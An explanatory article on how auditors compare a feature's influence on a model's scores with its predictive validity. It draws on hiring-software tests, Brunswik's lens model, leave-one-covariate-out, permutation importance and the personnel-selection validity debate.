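# Measuring the gap between a feature's influence on a model's decisions and its predictive validity

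## What is the gap between a feature's influence and its predictive validity?

Employers, hospitals and lenders use statistical models to predict things they cannot yet observe, such as how well an applicant will do a job or whether a borrower will repay. Such a model takes in a description of a case and returns a score or a decision. Part of the description may move the score a great deal but have little to do with the result the users want to predict. Researchers who audit models therefore try to measure how far a part of the description moves the score, separately measure how well it predicts the result, and then compare the two.

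A test of commercial hiring software illustrates why a feature's influence and its predictive validity need to be measured separately. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting in Munich tried software from Retorio, a local startup, that rates applicants' personalities from video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, a test subject scored as much more conscientious and considerably less neurotic with a bookshelf or a piece of art in the background than with a plain background. Retorio replied that such factors count in a normal job interview too. The journalists showed that the background changes the score, but they could not tell whether a bookshelf predicts how someone will work, because a mock applicant has no job performance to check the score against. People with bookshelves could plausibly differ, on average, from people without them, but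 someone would have to check.

### Terms

A *feature* is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a column in a table, a phrase in a résumé or a bookshelf in a video frame. The *outcome* is the actual result that the model is used to predict, such as job performance, disease or default. A feature's *influence* (many papers call it reliance) is how much the model's outputs change because of it. Its *predictive validity* is how well it predicts the outcome in the population where the model is used. The bookshelf influences Retorio's scores, but its predictive validity is unknown.

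*Incremental validity* is how much a feature improves prediction when the other available features are already known. Suppose people with bookshelves do better at some desk job, but only because they have had more schooling, and the application form already asks about schooling. Having a bookshelf has predictive validity but no incremental validity, so a model that already makes proper use of schooling has no statistical reason to change its score because of a bookshelf. Most models use many overlapping features, so incremental validity is usually the right measure to compare with influence.

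Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, call influence above what the evidence supports an *excess*, and influence below it a *shortfall*. Measuring either requires a *predictive reference*, an explicit standard for how much influence the evidence supports. The reference can be the true outcome rule, if a simulation supplies one, or a statistical model that the auditors fit to the same data. Wu and Xiao gave off-the-shelf language models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient should come first. They swapped one patient's values on certain fields and recorded how much the probability of choosing that patient changed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it changed by 24 percentage points in a condition where the reference did not change, and by 21 points in a condition where the reference changed by 23. An auditor who looked only at the model's choices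 would report two similar effects, but almost all of the first is excess, while the second is close to what the data warranted.

A changed decision does not by itself show that a feature has too much or too little influence for its predictive validity, or even that the model made a mistake. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for invented candidates and varied the wording and layout while holding qualifications fixed. They scored the résumés with small open language models in a research setting. The best of these, Llama-3.1-8B, put the stronger candidate ahead in 78% of the pairs where one candidate was stronger, yet changes in presentation altered 29.6% of its pairwise decisions. Presentation carried no information about competence in this design, so all of its influence was excess, though any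 single reversal may have corrected a wrong decision. Two baseline keyword-matching programs altered only 4 to 5% of their decisions, partly because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases. They put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time, so a model can be little affected by a useless feature and still predict poorly.

### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists compared influence with predictive validity in human judges long before anyone did so for software. Egon Brunswik held that people have no direct access to the thing they judge and must infer it from imperfect *cues*, his word for what is here called a feature. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman et al., 2025) describes the resulting diagram, in which the cues stand in the middle, like a lens. Lines on the left join the cues to the outcome, and the strength of each line is that cue's *ecological validity*, which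 corresponds to predictive validity. Lines on the right join the same cues to the person's judgment, and their strength is *cue utilization*, which corresponds to influence. The correlation between judgment and outcome is the judge's *achievement*. According to Kaufmann et al., Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider introduced the lens idea but had no interest in quantifying it.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to expert judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond also had the same patients' scores on a standard IQ test, the kind of outcome data the bookshelf test lacked, so he could calculate how each factor correlated with both measured IQ and each clinician's estimates. The median achievement was 0.47.

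A series of papers in 1964 turned the diagram into algebra. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the result. The analyst runs two linear regressions on the same cases and the same features, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judgment. The *lens model equation* then splits achievement into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

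- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between judgment and outcome.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment: how well the best linear combination of the features correlates with the outcome.
- $R_s$ is the consistency of the judge: how well a fixed linear rule reproduces the judgments.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It reaches 1 when the judge weights the features in the same proportions as the outcome does.
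- $C$ is the correlation between the leftovers of the two regressions. It is above zero if, for example, the judge draws on valid information that the analyst left out.

A gap between influence and predictive validity lowers $G$. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and found that human judges averaged 0.81 on $G$, 0.80 on $R_s$ and 0.55 on achievement. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues, where $G$ averaged 0.71, than in tasks with fewer, where it averaged 0.88.

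A simple scoring formula has a perfect consistency of 1, but products built on language models may not. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International submitted identical CVs to two commercial recruitment platforms in early 2026. One of them, Talenteria, returned scores between 5.5 and 7.23 out of ten for the same CV and the same post. (The company says it has since updated its models.) Such variation lowers $R_s$, and therefore accuracy, even if the average weight on every feature is right.

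With language models, researchers can also distinguish failing to notice a cue from noticing it without using it, which is hard to do with people. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) built 500 test scenarios, asked 13 language models directly to identify a cue, and separately measured how strongly the cue affected their judgments. Models that could identify the same evidence differed widely in how much it changed their answers. A model may therefore have noticed a feature even when it gives the feature less weight than the feature's predictive validity warrants.

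### A running example

For example, suppose the outcome is $Y = x + e$ and the model's score is $S = x + z$, where $x$, $z$ and $e$ are independent and each has variance 1. Here $x$ could be a relevant skill, $z$ the bookshelf, and $e$ everything about later performance that no application could reveal. Then $z$ has neither predictive nor incremental validity, but it contributes half the variance of the score, which is $1 + 1 = 2$.

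The score and the outcome share only $x$, so their covariance is 1. Each has variance 2, so their correlation is $1/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) = 0.50$. Without $z$, the score is just $x$, with variance 1, and the correlation rises to $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$.

The lens model equation shows where accuracy is lost. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from the two features is $x$ alone, so $R_e = 0.71$. The score is an exact linear function of the features, so $R_s = 1$ and the term with $C$ is zero. Matching, $G$, is the correlation between $x$ and $x + z$, which is 0.71, so accuracy is $0.71 \times 0.71 \times 1 = 0.50$. Dropping $z$ from the score raises $G$ to 1 and accuracy to $R_e$, the highest that any score made from these features can reach given the noise $e$.

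The excess becomes a shortfall if $z$ does matter, so that the outcome is $x + z + e$, but the model ignores it.

| | Excess: outcome $x + e$, score $x + z$ | No gap: outcome $x + e$, score $x$ | Shortfall: outcome $x + z + e$, score $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_e$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| $R_s$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $G$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| $r_a$ | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

$G$ is 0.71 for both the excess and the shortfall. It shows that the weights are wrong but not in which direction, so an auditor has to compare the weights feature by feature. Overall accuracy is even less informative. An employer who learned only that a score correlates 0.50 with job performance might be satisfied, since the human judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection averaged 0.55, and would not know that half of the score's variance came from the bookshelf feature.

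### How a useless feature gains weight

With enough cases, a regression of $Y$ on $x$ and $z$ would give $z$ a weight close to zero. The score $x + z$ gives $z$ a weight of one, and this difference needs an explanation.

Often nobody has fitted the model to $Y$. Talenteria, according to its website, uses OpenAI's models for initial screening. A general-purpose language model learns mainly from text, and it doesn't learn from how a particular employer's hires later perform unless someone adds that training. On both platforms that Privacy International tried, CVs that ChatGPT had written from the wording of the job description outscored human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions still had placeholder text in square brackets where a degree or a research topic belonged. The group suspects that keyword matching explains the higher scores.

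Other developers do fit their model, but to a flawed proxy for the outcome. A firm knows whom its recruiters picked, but much less about how well all the applicants would have performed, because it has performance records only for the people it hired (the problem of *selective labels*). If the recruiters favored bookshelves, their choices may have followed a rule like $L = x + z$, and a model that reproduces $L$ perfectly has exactly the score in the running example. It looks flawless when tested against the recruiters' choices, even though its correlation with $Y$ is still 0.50.

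In other cases, $z$ was informative at an earlier time or in another setting, but the population has changed. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example with open-weight research models whose task was to tell human writing from AI writing. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the training data improved the models' answers on newspaper and textbook passages. On chat messages, the same addition inverted their answers, so that they tended to rank human and AI texts the wrong way round. The patterns that separate human from AI writing in news did not carry over to chat.

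### Prediction, causation and law

A feature can have predictive validity without causing the outcome. A shadow on an X-ray, for example, can be evidence of pneumonia but does not cause it. In the lens model, the cues are typically effects of the thing judged, and an effect can be excellent evidence of its cause. Influence, however, is causal within the model, meaning that changing the feature changes the output.

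Whether a feature causes the outcome begins to matter once people can alter the feature on purpose. If applicants hear that bookshelves help, they will put up bookshelves without becoming better workers, and any predictive value bookshelves had will fall. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) gives a similar example from university admissions. To prevent manipulation, a university might require that its decisions depend less on self-reported hours of community service than on exam scores.

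Wu and Xiao expressly leave open whether using a feature is lawful or fair, and the answers can conflict with the statistical one. Vebman discusses a fairness criterion called conditional statistical parity, under which a decision may not depend on a sensitive attribute once the legitimate attributes are held fixed. The attribute must therefore have zero influence, however well it predicts the outcome. A predictive reference requires zero influence only where the feature has no incremental validity, so no model can meet both requirements when a sensitive attribute improves prediction.

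Some definitions don't separate whether a feature is predictive from whether a model should be allowed to use it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a candidate's attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones and requires that the irrelevant ones have no effect. Its examples of irrelevant attributes include unrelated hobbies, which presumably don't predict job performance, and demographics, which count as irrelevant whether or not they predict it.

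US employment law also considers how often applicants from different groups are selected, which is distinct from both influence and predictive validity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million real applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's algorithms. When each position was judged separately under the standards of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the results had an adverse impact on Black applicants. That finding doesn't depend on which features produced the scores or whether those features predict performance. Predictive validity matters later in the legal argument, because an employer can defend a practice with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity.

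## How is a feature's predictive validity established?

To measure how well a feature predicts an outcome, an auditor needs records of past cases that include both. The audited model is not used at this stage. The measurement is difficult because each applicant, patient or borrower has dozens of overlapping features, and the recorded outcomes are often incomplete or partly a matter of opinion.

### Association alone and association given the rest

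Statisticians call a feature's link to the outcome on its own a *marginal association*. They call its link to the outcome given the other features a *conditional association*, which is what incremental validity measures. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows with two small examples that neither kind of association implies the other.

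In the exclusive-or example, the features are two fair coin flips, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Neither coin has any marginal association with the outcome, because seeing one coin leaves the odds even, but the two coins together determine the outcome. An auditor who correlated features with the outcome one at a time would discard both.

In the noisy-copy example, the outcome equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little random noise. $X_2$ predicts the outcome very well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

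Conditional association depends on which other features are treated as known. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which of them relate to a disease at all, whether one is strictly necessary for the best prediction, or whether a particular group of tests could replace it. Each of these questions needs its own score. An audit would naturally condition on the other features the audited model receives, since the model could have used those instead.

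This choice causes problems when features overlap. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that a measure of importance should be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to the rest, but they note that people don't always want this. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much of the same information about its price, so each looks less important beside the other, although both are useful predictors. A pricing model that relies heavily on the number of rooms may therefore be making a reasonable choice between the two, and an auditor who tested only that feature would wrongly report excess influence.

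### Refitting without the feature

The most direct way to estimate incremental validity is *leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature):

1. Split the records into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit a model that predicts the outcome from all the features.
3. Fit another model by the same method, on the same records, without the feature of interest.
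4. Compute the average error of each model on the test part and subtract.

In symbols, with $L$ for the error on one case, $\hat f$ for the full model and $\hat f_{-j}$ for the model without feature $j$:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

The models with and without the feature must both be tested on records that neither was trained on. Adding a feature usually lets a model fit its training data a little better even if the feature is pure noise, so comparing training errors would make useless features look predictive.

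In the running example, the outcome is $Y = x + e$, where $x$ is skill, and $z$ is the bookshelf. With enough records to fit the models almost perfectly, the full model has a mean squared error of 1, all of it from $e$. Without $z$ the error is still 1, so the bookshelf scores 0. Without $x$ it rises to 2, so skill scores 1. If the model also has a noisy copy of $x$, whose noise has variance 0.1, dropping $x$ raises the error only to about 1.09, because the copy contains most of the same information. Dropping both raises it to 2, so auditors should test overlapping features as a group as well as individually.

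*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that dividing the result by the variance of the outcome makes LOCO a version of the usual $R^2$ comparison from regression that doesn't assume a straight-line relationship. LOCO's main practical drawback is that the model must be refit for each feature. Permutation importance avoids refitting by shuffling the feature's values, but it measures something else.

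### What the best possible predictor loses

LOCO results depend on the learning method. In the exclusive-or example, an ordinary linear regression can't predict the outcome with or without either coin, so both coins would appear useless. An importance score can describe one fitted model, a learning method, or the population that the data came from (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026, *xplainfi*), and predictive validity is a property of the population.

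Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a population version:

$$\psi_s = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,s}, P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ is the population and $V$ is any chosen measure of predictive performance, such as $R^2$ or the share of correct classifications. The function $f_0$ is the best predictor that uses all the features, and $f_{0,s}$ is the best predictor that ignores feature $s$. The difference in $V$ between them is the performance that even an ideal predictor would lose without feature $s$. This is the closest this literature comes to a formal definition of incremental validity.

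The ideal predictors are unknown, so analysts approximate them with flexible machine learning. Williamson and colleagues recommend *cross-fitting*, which means dividing the data into several parts, testing on each part a model trained on the others, and averaging the results. Under certain conditions this yields valid confidence intervals, except when the true importance is zero. The two ideal predictors are then identical, so the case-by-case differences between them vanish and the usual formula for the margin of error no longer works. This is a problem for audits, which often examine features suspected of being useless. The remedy is to estimate performance with the feature on one half of the data and without it on the other half. Williamson and colleagues also describe a test of whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold, since even a trivial contribution becomes statistically significant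 in a large enough sample.

Zhao and Williamson (2026) show in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* that, with squared error, a feature's importance in a pair of fitted models, a full one with the feature and a reduced one without it, differs from the population value by the reduced model's avoidable error minus the full model's. A poor full model therefore makes the feature look less valuable than it is, and a poor reduced model makes it look more valuable. They simulated 1,000 cases with 60 features, two of which mattered, each with a true importance of 0.071. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% of the time with a logistic regression of the correct form, but only 57.5% of the time with a default random forest, which averages many decision trees. The random forest's average estimate was 0.059.

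Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that this is the normal situation. They think neural networks and random forests with many inputs are unlikely to approach the ideal model as quickly, as data accumulate, as the theory behind the intervals requires. When models approach it too slowly, their own error makes up most of the error in the importance score. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions of many models and measuring importance in the combined predictor, because averaging the importance scores of separate models smooths out chance variation but leaves each model's error in place.

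*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) avoids LOCO's second model by keeping the full model and replacing the feature with artificial values that are plausible given the other features. This correctly identifies a useless feature if either the model or the method of generating values is accurate, whereas LOCO needs two accurate models. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) tests a feature without splitting the data. It generates two artificial versions of the feature, one predicted from the other features and one predicted from the other features plus the outcome, each with random residuals added. If the feature adds nothing, knowing the outcome doesn't help predict the feature, so the model should do equally well with either version. A rank test on the errors checks this.

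None of these methods solves the problem of heavily overlapping features. Zhao and Williamson also used about 800 features of HIV's outer protein to predict which of 611 laboratory versions of the virus an antibody would neutralize. Their two methods agreed on the three most important groups of features, including the site where the antibody binds. For single features within that site, the intervals from the population method often included zero, probably because neighboring features shared the information. A hiring auditor testing hundreds of résumé phrases should expect the same difficulty in measuring the predictive validity of single phrases.

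### Outcomes that exist only for the people selected

All of this assumes that the records contain outcomes for a representative sample of cases. That assumption fails when labels are selective, as when employers have outcomes only for the people they hired, or lenders only for the loans they made. This selection can make a useless feature look informative.

Suppose the employer in the running example hires the half of applicants with the highest score $x + z$, and all the quantities are normally distributed. The bookshelf has no correlation with performance among applicants, but a correlation of −0.30 among hires. People without a bookshelf needed more skill to get hired, so the hires who have one are less skilled on average. An auditor who had only the hires' personnel files would conclude that bookshelves predict poor work.

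A regression on both features would still give the bookshelf a weight of zero, because $x$ and $z$ fully determined who was hired. The weight is no longer guaranteed to be zero if recruiters also acted on something that predicts later performance but that the auditor has no record of, such as an impression from an interview, and more data on the same hires won't fix this.

Selection also weakens correlations that are real. In the same example, the score correlates 0.50 with performance among applicants but only 0.33 among hires. Psychologists call this *range restriction*: the hires all have fairly high scores, and the remaining differences between them are small compared with everything else that affects their work. The standard correction needs the observed correlation $r$ and the ratio $U$ of the standard deviation among applicants to the standard deviation among hires:

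$$r_c = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}$$

For an observed correlation of 0.20 and applicants 1.5 times as spread out as hires, the formula gives $0.30/\sqrt{1.05}$, or about 0.29. In the running example, $U$ is 1.66, and the formula corrects 0.33 back to 0.50. It works there because the employer selected on the score itself and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, two conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

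### Outcomes that are themselves judgments

Most studies of hiring measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are noisy. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cite average reliabilities of 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones, on a scale where 1 would mean no measurement error. They add that studies often don't document what the raters were told to consider. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.26. Applying the range-restriction formula with $U = 1.5$, also a routine adjustment, then raises it to 0.37, nearly twice the observed correlation.

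The reliability correction addresses only random error. Suppose supervisors like bookshelves as much as recruiters do, so that their ratings follow $x + z + e$ while true performance is still $x + e$. The bookshelf then correlates 0.58 with the ratings and not at all with performance. Refitting on fresh data would seem to confirm that the bookshelf is predictive, and dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability would increase it. To detect the problem, an auditor needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgment, such as a count of errors or a test of the work itself.

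### The dispute over hiring validities

A 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard reference on what predicts job performance for more than two decades. It reported only corrected figures. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of those corrections were too large.

There are two kinds of validity study. In a *predictive* study, applicants take a test and researchers measure their performance later. In a *concurrent* study, current employees take the test. Normally only predictive studies supply the spread of scores among applicants, which is needed to calculate $U$, the ratio of that spread to the spread among those hired. Meta-analysts therefore took $U$ from predictive studies and applied it to all the studies. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and the employees in them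 had almost never been hired on the test being studied. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test shrinks the spread of its scores to 0.60 of the original, which makes $U$ 1.67. If the firm instead hired on something that correlates 0.50 or less with the test, and took more than one applicant in ten, the spread stays at 0.90 of the original or above, and the right correction is generally under 10%.

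Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for estimating it. In some cases they also had newer data. The table shows some of the old and revised correlations with overall job performance. The last column gives the value that the correlation should exceed in about 90% of settings.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Low end across settings |
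|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The revision changes incremental validity even more. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues combined six common selection methods into the best weighted score. With the older validities, leaving out cognitive ability lowered the score's correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46. With the revised ones, it lowered the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.56. The revision also reduced the best weight on cognitive ability from 0.40 to 0.23, so a hiring model that gave it a weight of 0.30 would fall below the old predictive reference but exceed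 the new one.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the case against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction and described conditions in which that restriction can be substantial. Sackett and colleagues agreed that such conditions exist, but answered that they require both a correlation above 0.70 between the test and the original hiring method and a firm that hires at most one applicant in ten, which can't plausibly describe the average study. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argued that cognitive tests show similar uncorrected validity in concurrent and predictive studies, so the restriction is probably similar too. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* rejects that inference but concedes that loose use of the terms, including by its own authors, had added to the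 confusion.

Newer data suggest a lower correlation for today's jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Assuming a reliability of 0.60, correcting 0.16 up to the old 0.51 would require applicants' test scores to be about 2.8 times as spread out as those of hires. Even hiring only the top 5% on the test wouldn't produce that difference. This arithmetic doesn't settle how far to correct the older studies, and the argument continues. Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, for example, co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

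### Validity that varies

A predictor's average validity may not apply to a particular employer. Structured interviews have the highest average in the table, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for this spread, including differences between jobs, in how carefully employers design the interviews, and in what counts as performance. They note that a cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire, which has a lower average validity but a higher value at the low end of its range. They also encourage employers to look for studies from situations like their own.

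Validity also changes over time. The data behind the old figure for cognitive ability are more than 50 years old and come largely from manufacturing. The recent figure may be lower because performance now includes more teamwork and other interpersonal work, which depends less on cognitive ability. A predictive reference fitted to old records can go out of date, as can the model it is meant to check.

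A feature's predictive validity can differ between groups of people, and a pooled figure hides the difference. Research on selection methods often reports how far groups differ in their average scores, but that doesn't show whether a given score predicts equally well in each group. Validity can differ if, for example, one group's credit files contain more noise. Suppose that a feature correlates 0.71 with the outcome for 90% of applicants and has no relation to it for the other 10%. The correlation for all applicants is 0.65, so a model that relied on the feature equally for everybody would seem well justified, but all of the feature's influence would be excess for one applicant in ten. Checking each group separately can reveal this, but it needs far more data. An auditor with 1,000 records would have only 100 from the smaller group, and an estimated correlation of zero would have a 95% interval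 of roughly −0.20 to 0.20.

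## What does scrambling or removing a feature reveal?

Auditors can measure a feature's influence by *ablation*, which means altering the feature in the model's inputs while keeping the model fixed. They can shuffle the feature's values among cases, replace every value with the same one, or cover part of an image or text. They then record the change in either the model's error or its output. For the score with the useless bookshelf feature, these two measurements lead to opposite conclusions.

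### Shuffling one feature

Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests, but the procedure works for any model that an auditor can run:

1. Run the model on records with known outcomes and compute its average error.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the records, leaving the other columns in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered records and compute its average error again.
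4. Subtract the first error from the second.

With $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ for all the others, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

One shuffle can be unrepresentative, so Burk and colleagues advise repeating it and averaging the results. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead combine each record's value of the feature with the remaining values of every other record. With 1,000 records that takes 999,000 predictions, so they also offer a version that needs fewer predictions, which splits the records into halves and swaps the feature's values between them.

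Fisher and colleagues define *model reliance* as a ratio of errors:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected error with the feature switched}}{\text{expected error on the original data}}$$

A value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a value of 1 means the error stays the same. A value below 1 means scrambling reduces the error, which can happen if, for example, the model treats the feature as a good sign when it is a bad one.

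The ratio depends partly on how noisy the outcome is. In the running example, where the outcome is $x + e$ and the score is $x + z$, shuffling skill, $x$, raises the mean squared error from 2 to 4, so model reliance is 2. If $e$ had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the error would rise from 5 to 7 and the ratio would be only 1.4, even though the score uses skill in the same way. The error rises by 2 in both cases.

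### Change in error and change in output

The table gives the results of shuffling each feature in the running example and of replacing each with its mean of 0. The original error is 2.

| Alteration | New error | Change in error | Ratio of errors | Mean squared change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle skill, $x$ | 4 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffle bookshelf, $z$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Replace $x$ with its mean | 3 | +1 | 1.5 | 1 |
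| Replace $z$ with its mean | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Shuffling the bookshelf feature gives each applicant somebody else's value, which is as useless for predicting performance as their own, so the error stays at 2. Permutation importance is 0 and model reliance is 1, which Fisher and colleagues interpret as no reliance, even though the bookshelf contributes half the variance of the score. An auditor who looked only at error under shuffling would miss all of the feature's excess influence. Replacing the bookshelf feature with its mean exposes the problem, because it removes the noise and halves the error.

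The last column shows that the score responds to the bookshelf exactly as much as to skill. This response is the feature's influence as defined here. Measuring it doesn't require the outcome, so auditors can do it even when nobody has outcome data, as in the test of Retorio's software.

An identity used in a proof by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, connects the two kinds of measure. With squared error, and with $f$ and $\tilde f$ for the model's predictions before and after shuffling,

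$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \tilde f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f)(f - \tilde f)\big]$$

The first term is the change in output. The second depends on whether the model's errors are related to the feature's contribution to its predictions. For skill, the terms are 2 and 0. For the bookshelf, they are 2 and −2, because the score is too high for exactly the applicants whose bookshelf value raised it.

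The second term averages zero for a linear model fitted to the outcome by least squares, when importance is measured on the records used to fit it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that permutation importance also equals the squared change in output when the model is a perfect predictor. The two measures should therefore agree for a well-fitted model. They differ for a model that was not fitted to the outcome, such as a general-purpose language model scoring résumés, and an audit is most likely to find excess influence in such models.

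An auditor with outcome data can use this disagreement. Suppose that the features are independent with variance 1, that the model gives a feature the weight $b$, and that the best weight is $\beta$. Shuffling the feature then changes the output by $2b^2$ on average and the error by $2b\beta$, so the ratio of the second to the first is $\beta/b$. The ratio is 1 for skill, which has the right weight, and 0 for the bookshelf, whose best weight is zero. A ratio between 0 and 1 means that the feature's weight is too large, and a ratio above 1 means that it is too small. If the model ignores a feature, shuffling it changes neither the output nor the error, however valuable the feature is, so shuffling can't show that the model should have used it.

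This comparison also requires measuring error against the right outcome. If the auditor uses the recruiters' choices, $x + z$, shuffling the bookshelf raises the error from 0 to 2, which equals the change in output, so the model's weight on the bookshelf appears justified.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separately define different kinds of irrelevant feature. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, and irrelevant to risk if the best achievable error is the same without it. They warn against substituting one method for another when the two test for different kinds of irrelevance, or benchmarking such methods against each other. They also distinguish a feature that has no effect anywhere from one that has no effect near a particular case. Small changes in income might not affect a credit model's output for most applicants but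 change it sharply near a cutoff, so an auditor who tested only a few cases could miss the effect.

### Impossible cases

Shuffling can also make a feature look important when it has no effect on the prediction for any real case. Ewald and colleagues construct an example with two identical features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are unrelated to the outcome. All the variables have variance 1, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real data the features cancel, so the prediction is always 0 and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match between the two features and raises the error to 3, so the permutation importance of $x_1$ is 2, the same as for skill in the running example.

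Measuring the change in output doesn't help, since that is also 2. This happens because shuffling creates cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, though no real cases do. Borgonovo and colleagues mention shuffled records of retired children and of people who finished high school before they were born. A model has had no chance to learn sensible predictions for such people, so its outputs for them reveal little about how it treats real people.

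Ordinary model fitting can produce the same pattern. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with two useless features, one a slightly noisy copy of the other, and fitted a linear model with interactions to 70% of them. The model explained more than 99% of the variance in the test data, but it included the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. These terms nearly cancel on unscrambled records, yet both features appeared relevant when measured by permutation importance.

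Whether this is a false alarm depends on how people will use the model. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always match, neither has any influence in practice. But if applicants can change one without the other, for example by rewriting a job title but not the job code, the combinations that shuffling creates may start to appear, and the model will respond to them.

### Conditional shuffling

The usual remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, do this as follows:

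1. Train a separate model to predict the feature from all the other features.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, which leaves a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the records and add them back to the predictions.
4. Run the audited model with these new values and compare its error with the original error.

In Ewald and colleagues' example, $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ perfectly, so every residual is 0 and the new values equal the old ones. The importance of $x_1$ therefore falls from 2 to 0.

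Chamma and colleagues compared the two kinds of shuffling on simulated data with 300 records and 100 features. As they increased the correlation among features, ordinary shuffling flagged useless features more often than the intended 5% of the time, while conditional shuffling stayed at 5%. They also trained research models on data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. When the models predicted age, conditional shuffling rejected 16 of 66 brain measurements that ordinary shuffling had marked as important. The simulations are stronger evidence because nobody knows which of those brain measurements are truly important. *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test for whether impossible cases have inflated a particular score, which could help an auditor decide whether conditional shuffling is necessary.

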